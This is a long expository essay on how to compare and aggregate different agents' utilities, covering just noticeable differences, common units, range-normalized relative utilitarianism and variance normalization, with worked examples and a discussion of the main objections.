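Judgements have no obvious feature of this kind. A political activist in jail might want to be at a resort and still think it better to be herself in jail than a corrupt politician at the resort. Someone who believes in maximizing total happiness and someone who believes in absolute moral duties might each think their own life far better than the other's. These judgements need not come with the same level of attention or excitement, or with any. A person can also be sure that their father's health matters more than the laundry without knowing how many times more.

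Measuring other judgements against something that everyone cares about, such as money or survival, doesn't help. In 2019 the research organization IDinsight asked people in Ghana and Kenya to choose between saving a child's life in their community and cash for the community. When the cash reached $10 million, the largest amount on offer, 38% still chose to save the life. Of those who switched to the cash at some smaller amount, 54% did so below $30,000. Some people seem to value a life hundreds of times more than others do if we use money as the unit, but the same people seem to care hundreds of times less about money if we use lives. Asking everyone to answer on a scale from 0 to 10 has a similar problem, because nothing ensures that one person's 7 means as much as another's.

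Choices have the same problem because they often express judgements. They also show only what an agent would pick, and a mind could plan and choose without feeling drawn to anything or believing that anything matters. We know the one-goal, four-goal and open-ended agents only through their choices, so we would need to know more about them to compare them by mental features.

Similar questions arise for animals. Suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% of the way to its worst state is at −0.09, and an ant that is 50% of the way to its worst is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. To estimate the real ranges, researchers need an observable feature that correlates with intensity of experience, such as how much information an animal processes. Comparing animals this way is plausible only if their experiences have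 broadly similar structures, functions and origins. That might not hold for a being made of silicon, such as an AI system that had experiences.

There is still some reason for cautious optimism about comparing beings made of different materials. Sceptics once thought that comparisons between humans were impossible, and later that comparisons between species were, but rough methods now exist for both. A rough comparison is enough for many decisions, such as whether to save an elephant or an ant from a fire. Unlike ants, AI systems might one day be able to describe their experiences, although we would need reasons to believe them. Comparisons might also be easier if welfare depends on desires or choices, which are easier to observe than experiences, but the benefit is limited because choices have no shared measure of strength.

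### Counting noticeable differences

Another possible measure is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that someone detects with a given reliability, usually 75% of the time. In 1834 Ernst Weber studied how much heavier a weight has to be before people notice. According to Weber's law, the just noticeable difference is a fixed proportion of the starting amount. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed it as a unit for ethics: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

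Luce used the same idea to correct the standard account of preference. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so people are indifferent between a cup with any number of grains and a cup with one more. Yet most people care whether their coffee has no sugar or thousands of grains. Luce's model says that an agent prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) is greater than δ, the agent's just noticeable difference in utility. We can then count the noticeable steps between any two options. If we multiply the agent's utilities by ten, δ also grows tenfold, so the number of steps stays the same.

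Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use these steps to compare people. If x is two steps better than y for one person and one step worse for another, they count the first person's preference as stronger. They prove that society should add up the steps, given an axiom they call Consistency, which applies when a choice changes only what one person gets. Society must then share that person's preference, or be indifferent if that person can't tell the options apart.

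The proof depends on what happens right at the threshold. Suppose we improve Ann's share by exactly one just noticeable difference. She doesn't notice, so society must be indifferent, which means that society's utility has risen by no more than its own threshold. If the improvement is slightly larger, Ann notices, so society's utility must have risen by more than its threshold. Society's utility has no sudden jumps, so an improvement of exactly one step for Ann must raise it by exactly one threshold. The same is true of Ben, whatever Ann has. One of Ann's steps therefore always counts as much as one of Ben's, and for changes that consist of whole steps, society maximizes

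u_Ann/δ_Ann + u_Ben/δ_Ben.

Each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference, so more sensitive people have more weight.

Suppose Ann and Ben are to share 30 units of some good. Ann notices increases above 5%, while Ben only notices increases above 10.25%, which equals two successive 5% increases. If Weber's law holds for both, their total number of noticeable steps is largest when Ann gets 20 units and Ben gets 10. Compared with 15 units each, Ann gains about 5.9 steps and Ben loses about 4.2.

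Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that counting steps matches common moral intuitions. Most people would give the parking space near the office to a colleague in a wheelchair, because the longer trip is much harder for him than for someone who can walk. Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a wine expert who can tell a fine bottle from an ordinary one and a novice who can't. The rule gives the fine bottle to the expert, which seems unfair if she became an expert by having good wine in the past. They reply that the rule is for a single period, and that a fuller theory would count what the novice could learn to notice.

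Ng, who reached a similar result in 1975, points out that Consistency assumes people care only about their own goods. That assumption rules out most of the conflicts we want to settle. When Ann and Carl disagree about A, B and C, they share one outcome, so we can't change Ann's while keeping Carl's the same. Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods. The theorem then covers shared outcomes, but he concedes that it also needs information that consumer choices alone don't provide.

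Noticing small differences also isn't the same as caring about them. The one-goal agent has only two outcomes, so we can say only that success is at least one step better than failure. If we count its success as one step, and each goal the four-goal agent achieves as one step, the four-goal agent has four times as much at stake. But we could also count the differences in probability that an agent can detect. A one-goal agent that can detect a change of one percentage point in its chances has 100 steps between certain failure and certain success, and one that can detect only ten points has 10. The first would have ten times the weight of the second, although both want the same thing. An agent's weight would grow without limit as its calculations became more precise.

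The theorem doesn't strictly apply to any of these agents, because it assumes that everyone could always be noticeably better or worse off. The one-goal agent can't do better than achieving its goal, and the four-goal agent can't do better than achieving all four. The open-ended agent could always do better, but it can't do worse than having no units.

### A unit outside the agents

Caradonna and Raines compare utilities without trying to measure anything inside the agents. They start from quasilinear utility, a case familiar to economists in which each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus a value for everything else they own. Suppose Ann values a concert ticket at £30 and Ben values it at £12. An extra £5 raises each person's utility by 5, however much money they have and whether or not they have the ticket. Money therefore provides a common scale, on which the ticket is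 worth more to Ann.

They generalize this to "virtual commodities", which are rules for changing the state of the world by any amount t, such as giving everyone t more pounds. Adding zero must change nothing, and adding 2 and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5. A group's utilities are comparable when there is a virtual commodity for which adding t raises every member's utility by exactly t, whatever the starting state.

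The commodity can be an increase in all quantities by the same proportion instead of a physical good. Such an increase is a common unit for people whose utility is the logarithm of what they consume.

A common unit requires that, from any starting point, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. Caradonna and Raines test for this using each person's gradient, which lists how fast their utility rises with a small change in each direction. The test is whether any weights that sum to 1, some of which may be negative, make the weighted total of the gradients zero. If such weights exist at even one point, there is no common unit, because a change that raised everyone's utility at a rate of 1 would also raise the weighted total of their utilities at a rate of 1, but no small change can do that when the total's gradient is zero. If no such weights exist at any point, a common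 unit exists under a mild technical condition.

If two people want exactly opposite things, their gradients point in opposite directions and cancel out, so there is no common unit. The test also fails if Ben has the same preferences as Ann but all his numbers are twice as large, since weights of 2 for Ann and −1 for Ben give zero. Halving Ben's numbers fixes this. The theory therefore requires people with identical preferences to have identical utilities, apart from a constant. If Ann and Ben would make all the same choices, the theory can't represent a case where Ann finds A a dream come true and Ben finds it merely bad. So the unit can't answer Jevons's question about whose feelings are stronger, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that it can.

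Real money often fails as a common unit, because an extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has many. In one example, a planner must choose which of two goods to tax. Either tax would raise the same revenue from three households, one of them twice as rich as the others. Measuring each household's utility in money at fixed prices favours taxing the second good, but these measures have no common unit. Their logarithms do, and using them favours taxing the first good.

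Given a common unit, the rest of the theory is more definite. Caradonna and Raines show that a planner who compares only differences in utility must add up the utilities, provided the planner meets standard conditions such as treating people alike and respecting unanimous preferences. But, as with Ann and Carl, there may be several common units, and adding up utilities in each could rank the options differently.

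For preferences over gambles, the units can also differ in kind. Suppose Ann and Ben will both receive the same prize, which is £0, £50 or £100. Both prefer more money, but Ann is cautious and Ben likes risk. Ann's utilities for the three prizes are 0, 0.9 and 1, and Ben's are 0, 0.2 and 1. Option P is £50 for certain, and option Q is a 50% chance of £100 and a 50% chance of nothing. (The theory covers gambles in which every prize has some chance, but giving each prize a tiny chance wouldn't change the results.)

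| Common unit | What the planner maximizes | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from £0 to £100 | Ann's utility + Ben's utility | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Moving probability from £0 to £50 | Ann's utility ÷ 0.9 + Ben's utility ÷ 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.06 |
| Raising the chances of £50 and £100 in the same proportion | Ann's utility × Ben's utility | 0.18 | 0.25 |

If everyone's utility scale runs from 0 to 1, moving the same amount of probability from each person's worst prize to their best raises everyone's utility equally. Using this shift as the common unit gives relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities after giving everyone the same range. Using a shift between other prizes gives a sum with different weights, which Harsanyi's theorem also allows.

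The last unit leads to the Nash product. If we raise the chances of £50 and £100 by half and reduce the chance of £0 to match, each person's average utility also rises by half. The logarithms of their utilities then rise by the same amount, so the logarithms share a unit. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities.

The planner can also combine the two kinds of change by adding a constant to each utility before multiplying them. Adding 1 to both Ann's and Ben's utilities makes P win again, by 2.28 to 2.25. Caradonna and Raines prove that if the group's preferences are varied enough, the only possibilities are weighted sums, the Nash product and these combinations. They say that choosing between them requires further economic or moral considerations.

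The choice of unit greatly affects the comparison between the one-goal and four-goal agents. Suppose that all five goals are compatible, and that we move probability away from an outcome where neither agent achieves anything. If we move it to an outcome where both achieve everything, the one-goal agent's success counts as much as all four of the other agent's goals together. Each of the four then counts a quarter as much as the single goal, and the two agents have equal total stakes. If we move it to an outcome where each agent achieves one goal, every goal counts the same, and the four-goal agent's total stake is four times as large. Both agents welcome both changes, so either could serve as the unit. For the open-ended agent, depending on the choice, the one-goal agent's success could count as much as ten units of what the open-ended agent pursues, or as much as a thousand.

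## Giving every agent the same best and worst

One of the common units that Caradonna and Raines consider is the move from an agent's worst outcome to its best. Range normalization makes that move worth the same for every agent. It replaces an agent's utility for each outcome x with

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)),

so the worst outcome gets 0, the best gets 1, and anything in between gets the fraction of the distance it covers. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these normalized utilities.

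Suppose Ann reports utilities of 13, 10.5 and 3 for A, B and C, and Carl reports −2, 0 and 2. Ann's numbers have a range of 10 and Carl's have a range of 4. Ann's normalized utility for B is (10.5 − 3) / 10 = 0.75, and Carl's is (0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reported utilities | 11 | 10.5 | 5 |
| Ann, normalized | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Carl, normalized | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of normalized utilities | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

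A scores higher on the reported numbers only because Ann used a longer scale. After normalization B scores higher, and it still would if Ann had multiplied all her numbers by a thousand.

The formula doesn't work for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because it would divide by zero. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives such an agent 0 for everything, which removes it from the sum. The formula also fails for the open-ended agent, which has no best outcome. Every other agent has a total stake of 1, so each of the four-goal agent's goals counts 0.25.

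Hausman thought this rule was the only one available to a preference theory of welfare and used its results to attack the theory. Others recommend the rule. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) reports that Arrow had already discussed it in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) lists reasons why computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods normalize utilities. One is that it resembles giving each voter one vote. Another is that it stops people from gaining by exaggerating, since without it someone who reported enormous utilities for every item would receive all of them. These reasons apply equally to rules that make each person's utilities add up to 1, so defenders of range normalization use axioms to argue for it in particular.

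### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for turning individuals' preferences into a single social ranking can meet all of a short list of conditions. The ranking must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. It must respect unanimous preferences, and no individual may dictate it. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's ranking of two options not depend on what people think of any other option.

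Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce to argue that this last condition is too strict. A planner has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth will die of an illness unless the planner chooses y. Choosing y is plainly better, but to see that the four children have little at stake, the planner has to compare an extra toy with other things that could happen to them, such as dying themselves.

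*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's condition, mainly by dropping the requirement that society ignore how strongly people prefer things. Society may disregard an option only when it is redundant, meaning that there is a gamble over the other options that everyone considers exactly as good. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition and weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions.

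The reason is easiest to see in Peitler and Schlag's own derivation, which uses a stronger condition. Suppose first that A and C are the only options. A is best for Ann and worst for Carl, and C is the reverse. If we swap the two people's names and then swap the names of the options, we are back where we started. A planner who treats people alike and ignores labels must therefore be indifferent between A and C. By Harsanyi's theorem the planner maximizes a weighted sum, and on the 0 to 1 scale A scores Ann's weight and C scores Carl's, so the two weights must be equal.

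Suppose a compromise, B, becomes available. Ann thinks B is as good as a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, and Carl thinks it is as good as a 50% chance of each. Peitler and Schlag require that adding an option not change how society ranks the others if each person finds the new option exactly as good as some gamble over them. A and C must therefore still tie, so the weights stay equal, and B wins with a total of 1.25, against 1 each for A and C.

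The argument depends mainly on the condition about adding B, which lets only the best and worst outcomes affect the scale. This rules out treating B as evidence about the other options, for example that Carl has less to lose from A because he doesn't much like the compromise either. Dhillon and Mertens assume less, because B isn't redundant in their sense, which would require a single gamble that matches it for both Ann and Carl. They compensate partly by requiring continuity, so that small changes in preferences can't cause certain kinds of jump in the social ranking. Without continuity, someone's weight could depend on how many other people shared their preferences.

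Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, ask what a planner's choices reveal about the exchange rate between two people. They use three axioms:

- Separability requires the rate between Ann and Carl to depend only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance requires the rate to stay the same when someone changes their mind only about a redundant option. Börgers and Choo show that a chain of such changes can turn almost any preferences into any others, so nobody's weight can depend on what they want.
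- Anonymity then makes everyone's weight the same.

Invariance is the counterpart of the condition about adding B, and it also fixes the scale by its endpoints. Börgers and Choo describe how a planner with these habits would behave, but don't argue that planners should have them.

In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, Segal (2000) keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the resources society has to divide. Each person's weight is the inverse of the greatest utility they could get from those resources. The key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever receives it, which again equates people's best outcomes.

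Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, don't need to compare different sets of preferences or options. They add one condition to Harsanyi's, which applies when two people disagree about a pair of gambles and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, society must be indifferent too. Suppose the strength is s on each side. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, one person's weight times s must then cancel the other's weight times s, so the weights are equal. (They also assume that for each person there are two gambles that only that person cares about. This fails if two people have identical preferences.)

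The argument depends on how they measure the strength of a preference. To compare p and q for Ann, they find the gamble between her best and worst outcomes that she considers as good as p, do the same for q, and take the difference between the two chances of her best outcome. This equals the difference in her normalized utilities, so the definition already includes range normalization. Impartiality could equally be applied to a measure that doubled all of Carl's differences, and relative utilitarianism would then violate it.

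Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a normative judgement. They defend it as natural and easy to compute, but admit that these arguments are contentious. They also cite Robbins, who thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a matter of ethics, not science. They avoid Sen and Weymark's earlier objection about gambles and well-being by stipulating that the measure is the right one for social decisions, regardless of what people feel.

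### Other scales look just as fair

Sen objected that range normalization is no more even-handed than setting the worst outcome at 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli, writing about moral theories, similarly asked why we should equalize the gap between worst and best instead of the gap between average and best.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that both alternatives treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose that, of ten outcomes, Dora likes nine equally and dreads the tenth, while Emil dislikes nine equally and longs for the tenth. If each person's utilities must add up to 1, Dora's nine good outcomes get 1/9 each and Emil's one good outcome gets 1, so Emil has nine times as much at stake. If we instead equalize the gap between each person's average and best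 outcomes, Dora has nine times as much at stake. It's hard to see why either should have more influence, and range normalization gives them equal influence.

Sen's rule also depends on how we list the options. In the example of Ann and Carl, it selects B. But suppose we split A into two options that differ only in the colour of the paper they are printed on. Ann's favourite now counts twice, so all her utilities must shrink to keep their total at 1, while Carl's don't change because he values A at 0. As a result, C beats B by about 0.67 to 0.61. Range normalization still selects B because repeating an option doesn't change the best or the worst. We could fix Sen's rule by having the two versions of A share one option's weight, but we would then have to justify the weight of every option.

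These replies rule out Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives, but not equalizing the variance of people's utilities, which also treats Dora and Emil alike. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that several rules can be seen as giving agents equal influence, depending on how we measure the distance between an agent's utilities and those of an agent that doesn't care about anything. Equal influence means equal range if the distance is the largest gap on any single option, and equal variance if it is ordinary geometrical distance. So Sen was wrong that nothing favours one symmetrical rule over another, but symmetry alone isn't enough to choose between equalizing range and equalizing variance.

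### Some agents may have more at stake

Range normalization gives everyone's best and worst outcomes the same importance even when people care about them very differently. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention Luce and Raiffa's example of a rich person and a poor person who are offered small gambles over $1. If the dollar is all that either could gain or lose, the rule counts it equally for both.

According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, John Isbell and Segal answer that the rule treats people's best outcomes as equivalent because that is fair, not because it assumes people enjoy them equally. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a similar reason for limiting the influence of a "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise override everyone else's. Appealing to fairness is a good answer for someone who wants a fair procedure, but not for someone who, like Harsanyi,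 wants the scale to be factually accurate.

Peitler and Schlag illustrate the difference with a monopolist that either charges students $20 and adults $35 or must charge everyone $30. Measured in money, the single price is better for consumers as a whole, because adults' total gain from buying the product rises from $61,250 to $80,000, while students' gain falls from $10,000 to $2,500. Range normalization instead compares each group's gain with what it would get if the product were free, so adults' willingness to pay more doesn't give them extra weight. The single price raises adults from 25% of that maximum to about 33% and lowers students from 25% to about 6%. By this measure, separate prices are better if there are as many students as adults, but the single price is better if students make up less than about 29% of customers.

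Fleurbaey and Zuber also think the rule treats cautious people oddly. Suppose everyone's income must lie between £0 and £100, and three people have £20 each. One is neutral about risk, one mildly cautious and one very cautious. The neutral person's normalized utility is x/100, where x is their income. Let the mildly cautious person's be the square root of x/100 and the very cautious person's be its fourth root. An extra pound then adds about 0.010 to the neutral person's utility, 0.011 to the mildly cautious person's and 0.008 to the very cautious person's. So the rule gives the mildly cautious person the highest priority for the extra pound and the very cautious person the lowest, for no apparent reason.

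Another proposal is that an extra pound should count the same for everyone at the poverty line. If people are cautious, anyone below the line then has priority over anyone above it. The method needs a good that everyone wants more of and a level of it that counts as poverty, so it can't be used to compare the one-goal and four-goal agents.

### New options change the scale

Adding a new best or worst outcome changes an agent's range, and so changes how much everything else counts. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out, as Arrow did in 1951, that this can happen even if the new option is worse for everyone than an existing one.

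Suppose someone proposes option D. Ann thinks D is exactly as bad as C. Carl thinks D is terrible, worse than A by twice the gap between A and C. D is now the zero point of Carl's scale, so his normalized utilities for A, B and C change from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0.67, 0.83 and 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without D | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | – |
| Sum with D | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |

A now wins, although nobody wants D and nobody has changed their mind about the other options. If Ann controls the list of options, she can get her way by adding one that Carl detests. Karni and Weymark give a similar case with a new best option and concede that such a reversal "is arguably an unsatisfactory feature" of relative utilitarianism.

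One response is to scale each agent's utilities over every possible outcome instead of over the current menu. Adding D to the menu then leaves the scale unchanged, because D already counts toward it. Peitler and Schlag derive the menu version by assuming that society may consider which options are available but must ignore preferences about unavailable ones. They derive the version that covers all possible outcomes by assuming that society may consider those preferences but must ignore which options are available.

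The menu version also has serious problems. When there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule counts votes. In the kindergarten, x wins by four to one. If we instead scale over everything that could happen to the children, and an extra toy is worth a thousandth of the difference between the best outcome and death, the four children together gain 0.004 from x, while the fifth, who dies, loses nearly 1.

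Counting votes can also produce cycles. Suppose one agent ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. In two-way choices, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that such cycles can arise whenever we normalize within each decision separately, whichever statistic we use. They add that the menu version can't reflect that some decisions matter much more to one party than to another.

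Scaling over all possible outcomes is harder to apply, because we have to know what they are. It also doesn't fully remove the original problem, because the scale would still change if we discovered an outcome worse than any we had considered.

### Preferences with only two levels

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's strongest objection to range normalization is about how it treats cases where some preferences have only two levels. They consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, and who weighs what is at stake according to each theory by how probable she thinks that theory is.

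In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits, on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying.

For the absolutist theory, lying is as bad as anything can be, so it loses the full 1 on the normalized scale. For the utilitarian theory, if the family has five members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth 5 out of 20 billion, or 0.00000000025. Even after we multiply the absolutist's 1 by Sophie's 1% credence in absolutism, it is about 40 million times larger than the utilitarian's figure. Range normalization therefore implies that Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. MacAskill,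 Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this very implausible, and conclude that range normalization doesn't weigh the two theories equally.

The result depends on scaling over everything that could happen. If we scaled over only the two options at the door, each theory would have a stake of 1, so the theory in which Sophie has 99% credence would prevail and she should lie. But this menu version leads to circular choices and ignores the size of the stakes.

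The same arithmetic applies to agents if we replace credence with the number of agents. Suppose one agent cares only that nobody builds a dam on a certain river. Other agents want electricity, and each one's possible outcomes run evenly from 0 to 1,000 units. The dam would give each of them 10 more units. The first agent would lose 1 and each of the others would gain 0.01, so it would take more than a hundred of them to justify the dam. A single agent who wants electricity could never outweigh the first, because no gain can be larger than 1. The one-goal agent has the same advantage whenever its goal is at risk.

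Sophie's case is less forceful when applied to agents. Her truthfulness seems absurd partly because she is almost certain the absolutist theory is false. The wish to keep the river undammed can't be false, and the agent that has it counts as one agent like any other. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also acknowledge the argument that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If that argument is right, the case for equal influence is stronger for agents than for theories, but it's still an open question whether equal range gives agents equal influence.

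A defender can also say that the agent opposed to the dam does have more at stake. Each of the others values the 10 units as much as a change of one percentage point in its chance of getting its best outcome instead of its worst. The agent opposed to the dam values stopping it as much as a change from certain failure to certain success. On Karni and Weymark's measure, its preference is a hundred times stronger than each of the others'.

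The strength of that reply depends on the end points. If the amount of electricity could realistically vary only between 480 and 520 units, the same 10 units would be a quarter of the range, and five agents would be enough to justify the dam. Including outcomes of 0 and 1,000 units reduces the weight of those agents' ordinary concerns, however unlikely those outcomes are, because range normalization doesn't depend on how probable the best and worst outcomes are or where the others lie between them.

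## Equal say and equal variance

Range normalization ignores where outcomes lie between the best and the worst, so an agent that cares about half of all choices gets the same total stake as one that cares about hardly any. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose scaling by variance instead, which measures how widely an agent's utilities are spread over all possible outcomes. They argue that this rule best satisfies the principle of equal say, which requires a common scale to give each party the same influence on the joint decision.

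They make the argument mainly for moral theories, in cases like Sophie's, where the unit of each theory's ratings is as arbitrary as the unit of Ann's utilities. The mathematics is the same for people, and the abstract of *Statistical normalization methods* claims that equal variance most plausibly gives "all individuals or theories" an equal say. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, credits the two main results to earlier work by Cotton-Barratt on combining preferences, though the problem of moral uncertainty prompted that work.

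### Why the unit matters

Suppose someone is almost sure of average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, but has a little credence in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. The average and the total are the same in a world with one person, so we might choose units that make the two theories agree about one-person worlds. But in a world of eight billion, giving one person an extra unit of wellbeing raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. Total utilitarianism would then determine almost every real decision that affects the size of the population, even though she has little credence in it. If we instead made the theories agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism would determine almost all of them.

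MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give another example, in which someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining one-in-a-million credence is in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If a life has the same value on both views, as seems natural, a lie would have to save about 10^94 lives to be worthwhile, so she shouldn't lie even to save billions of people.

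In both examples, a unit that looks natural lets one theory override the other almost regardless of her credence. The same could happen with people if one of them had a preference as lopsided as the rule against lying. The principle of equal say is meant to prevent this.

### Three measures of spread

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduce three normalization methods, each of which gives every agent the same spread of utilities but measures spread differently:

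- Variance is the average squared gap between an outcome's utility and the agent's average utility. Its square root is the standard deviation, and variance normalization divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation.
- Mean absolute difference is the average gap in utility between two outcomes picked at random.
- Mean absolute deviation around the median is the average gap between an outcome's utility and the median, which is the middle value when we list the utilities in order.

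All three require a probability for each outcome, and it is hard to decide which outcomes and probabilities to use. The examples here treat every outcome as equally probable. If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, its utilities have no spread, so they are left unchanged and don't affect the decision.

Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.75 and 0, so their average is 0.583. The squared gaps from that average are 0.174, 0.028 and 0.340, so the variance is 0.181 and the standard deviation is about 0.425. Carl's utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.408. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives Ann a total stake of 2.35 and Carl a total stake of 2.45. Carl's is slightly larger because his middle option is exactly at his average, which makes his utilities less spread out. The compromise B still wins, with a total of 2.99, against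 2.35 for A and 2.45 for C.

The methods differ much more when the preferences have very different shapes. Suppose there are 100 outcomes and four agents, whose utilities before normalization all run from 0 to 1:

- The two-level agent gives 50 outcomes a utility of 0 and the other 50 a utility of 1.
- The outlier agent gives one outcome 0, one outcome 1 and the remaining 98 outcomes 0.5.
- The top-heavy agent gives one outcome 0 and the other 99 outcomes 1.
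- The bottom-heavy agent gives one outcome 1 and the other 99 outcomes 0.

The table shows each agent's total stake when we make the listed quantity equal to 1 for everyone.

| Quantity made equal | Two-level | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average to best | 2 | 2 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Worst to average | 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 100 |
| Standard deviation (same ranking as variance) | 2 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
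| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation around the median | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The top-heavy and bottom-heavy agents are the 100-outcome versions of Dora, who dreads one outcome, and Emil, who longs for one. Equalizing the gap between average and best, as Sepielli suggested, gives the top-heavy agent about 99 times the bottom-heavy agent's stake, so it fails the test of treating mirror-image preferences alike by a wider margin than before. Equalizing the gap between worst and average gives the bottom-heavy agent about 99 times the top-heavy agent's stake. This method has the same effect as Sen's rule when every agent has the same number of options.

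Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, isn't sure that the best and worst outcomes deserve the same treatment. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he says that the gap between the average and best outcomes appeals to him most, because an agent's job is to get from what a random policy would achieve to the best it can achieve. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, he adds that this gap is exactly how much utility an agent ignorant of its preferences would give up to learn them. He sees no similar meaning in the worst outcome. This is a reason for one agent to focus on its best outcome when planning. But when several agents share a decision, the outcome Dora dreads might well happen, and she cares as much about avoiding it as Emil does about getting the outcome he longs for.

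The table also shows that the two-level agent's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the outlier agent's have a standard deviation of about 0.07. After variance normalization, the outlier agent's total stake is therefore about seven times the two-level agent's. If we pick two different outcomes at random, the two-level agent prefers one to the other about 51% of the time, and the outlier agent does so only about 4% of the time. The outlier agent rarely has anything to gain or lose, so variance normalization gives it more influence when it does. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the same response to their own objection that range normalization favours two-level preferences.

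But variance normalization reduces a two-level agent's weight only if both levels are common. If one outcome in 100 violates the agent's goal, its total stake is about 10 instead of 2. So an absolute rule that people are rarely in a position to break would get much more weight than one they could break at any moment.

### Say as distance from indifference

In their first argument for variance normalization, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure an agent's say by its distance from indifference, since an indifferent agent has no influence on what a group chooses. They imagine that every agent starts out indifferent and has the same amount of credit to spend on moving its utilities apart. They then need a way to measure how far each agent moves.

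We can treat an agent's utilities as the coordinates of a point. Ann's utilities put her at (1, 0.75, 0) in three-dimensional space. Indifferent agents are on the line where all three coordinates are equal, such as (0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Ann's distance from indifference is her distance from the nearest point on that line, and both the nearest point and the distance depend on the measure:

- We can add up the gaps in each coordinate, as if we were walking along city blocks. The nearest point is then at Ann's median, 0.75, and the distance is 0.25 + 0 + 0.75 = 1. Dividing by the number of outcomes gives her mean absolute deviation around the median, 0.33.
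- We can measure in a straight line, which is the ordinary, or Euclidean, distance. The nearest point is then at her average, 0.583, and the distance is the square root of 0.174 + 0.028 + 0.340, which is about 0.736.
- We can use only the largest gap. The nearest point is then halfway between her best and worst outcomes, at 0.5, and the distance is 0.5, which is half her range.

Giving every agent the same distance from indifference therefore leads to median-deviation normalization, variance normalization or range normalization, depending on the measure.

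The paper and its appendix state that the Euclidean distance equals the standard deviation, which isn't quite right. The distance comes from the sum of the squared gaps, and the standard deviation comes from their average. So for n equally probable outcomes, the distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of n. Ann's distance is 0.425 × 1.732 = 0.736. The mistake doesn't matter when all the agents' utilities cover the same outcomes, because every agent's distance is then the same multiple of its standard deviation. But if we measured one agent over 3 outcomes and another over 12, equal distances would give the first agent twice the standard deviation of the second.

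An obvious objection is that the argument only moves the disagreement from the choice of scale to the choice of distance. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord partly accept this. They note that the three measures belong to an infinite family and that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right one for utilities. They favour it somewhat because it is the only member of the family that treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that someone with different mathematical taste might choose another measure.

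The measures differ in how much further an agent gets from indifference when it cares about one more outcome. Suppose that out of 100 outcomes, one agent gives a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, and another gives 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the rest. The second agent is twice as far from indifference if we add up the gaps, about 1.4 times as far if we use Euclidean distance, and no further if we use the largest gap.

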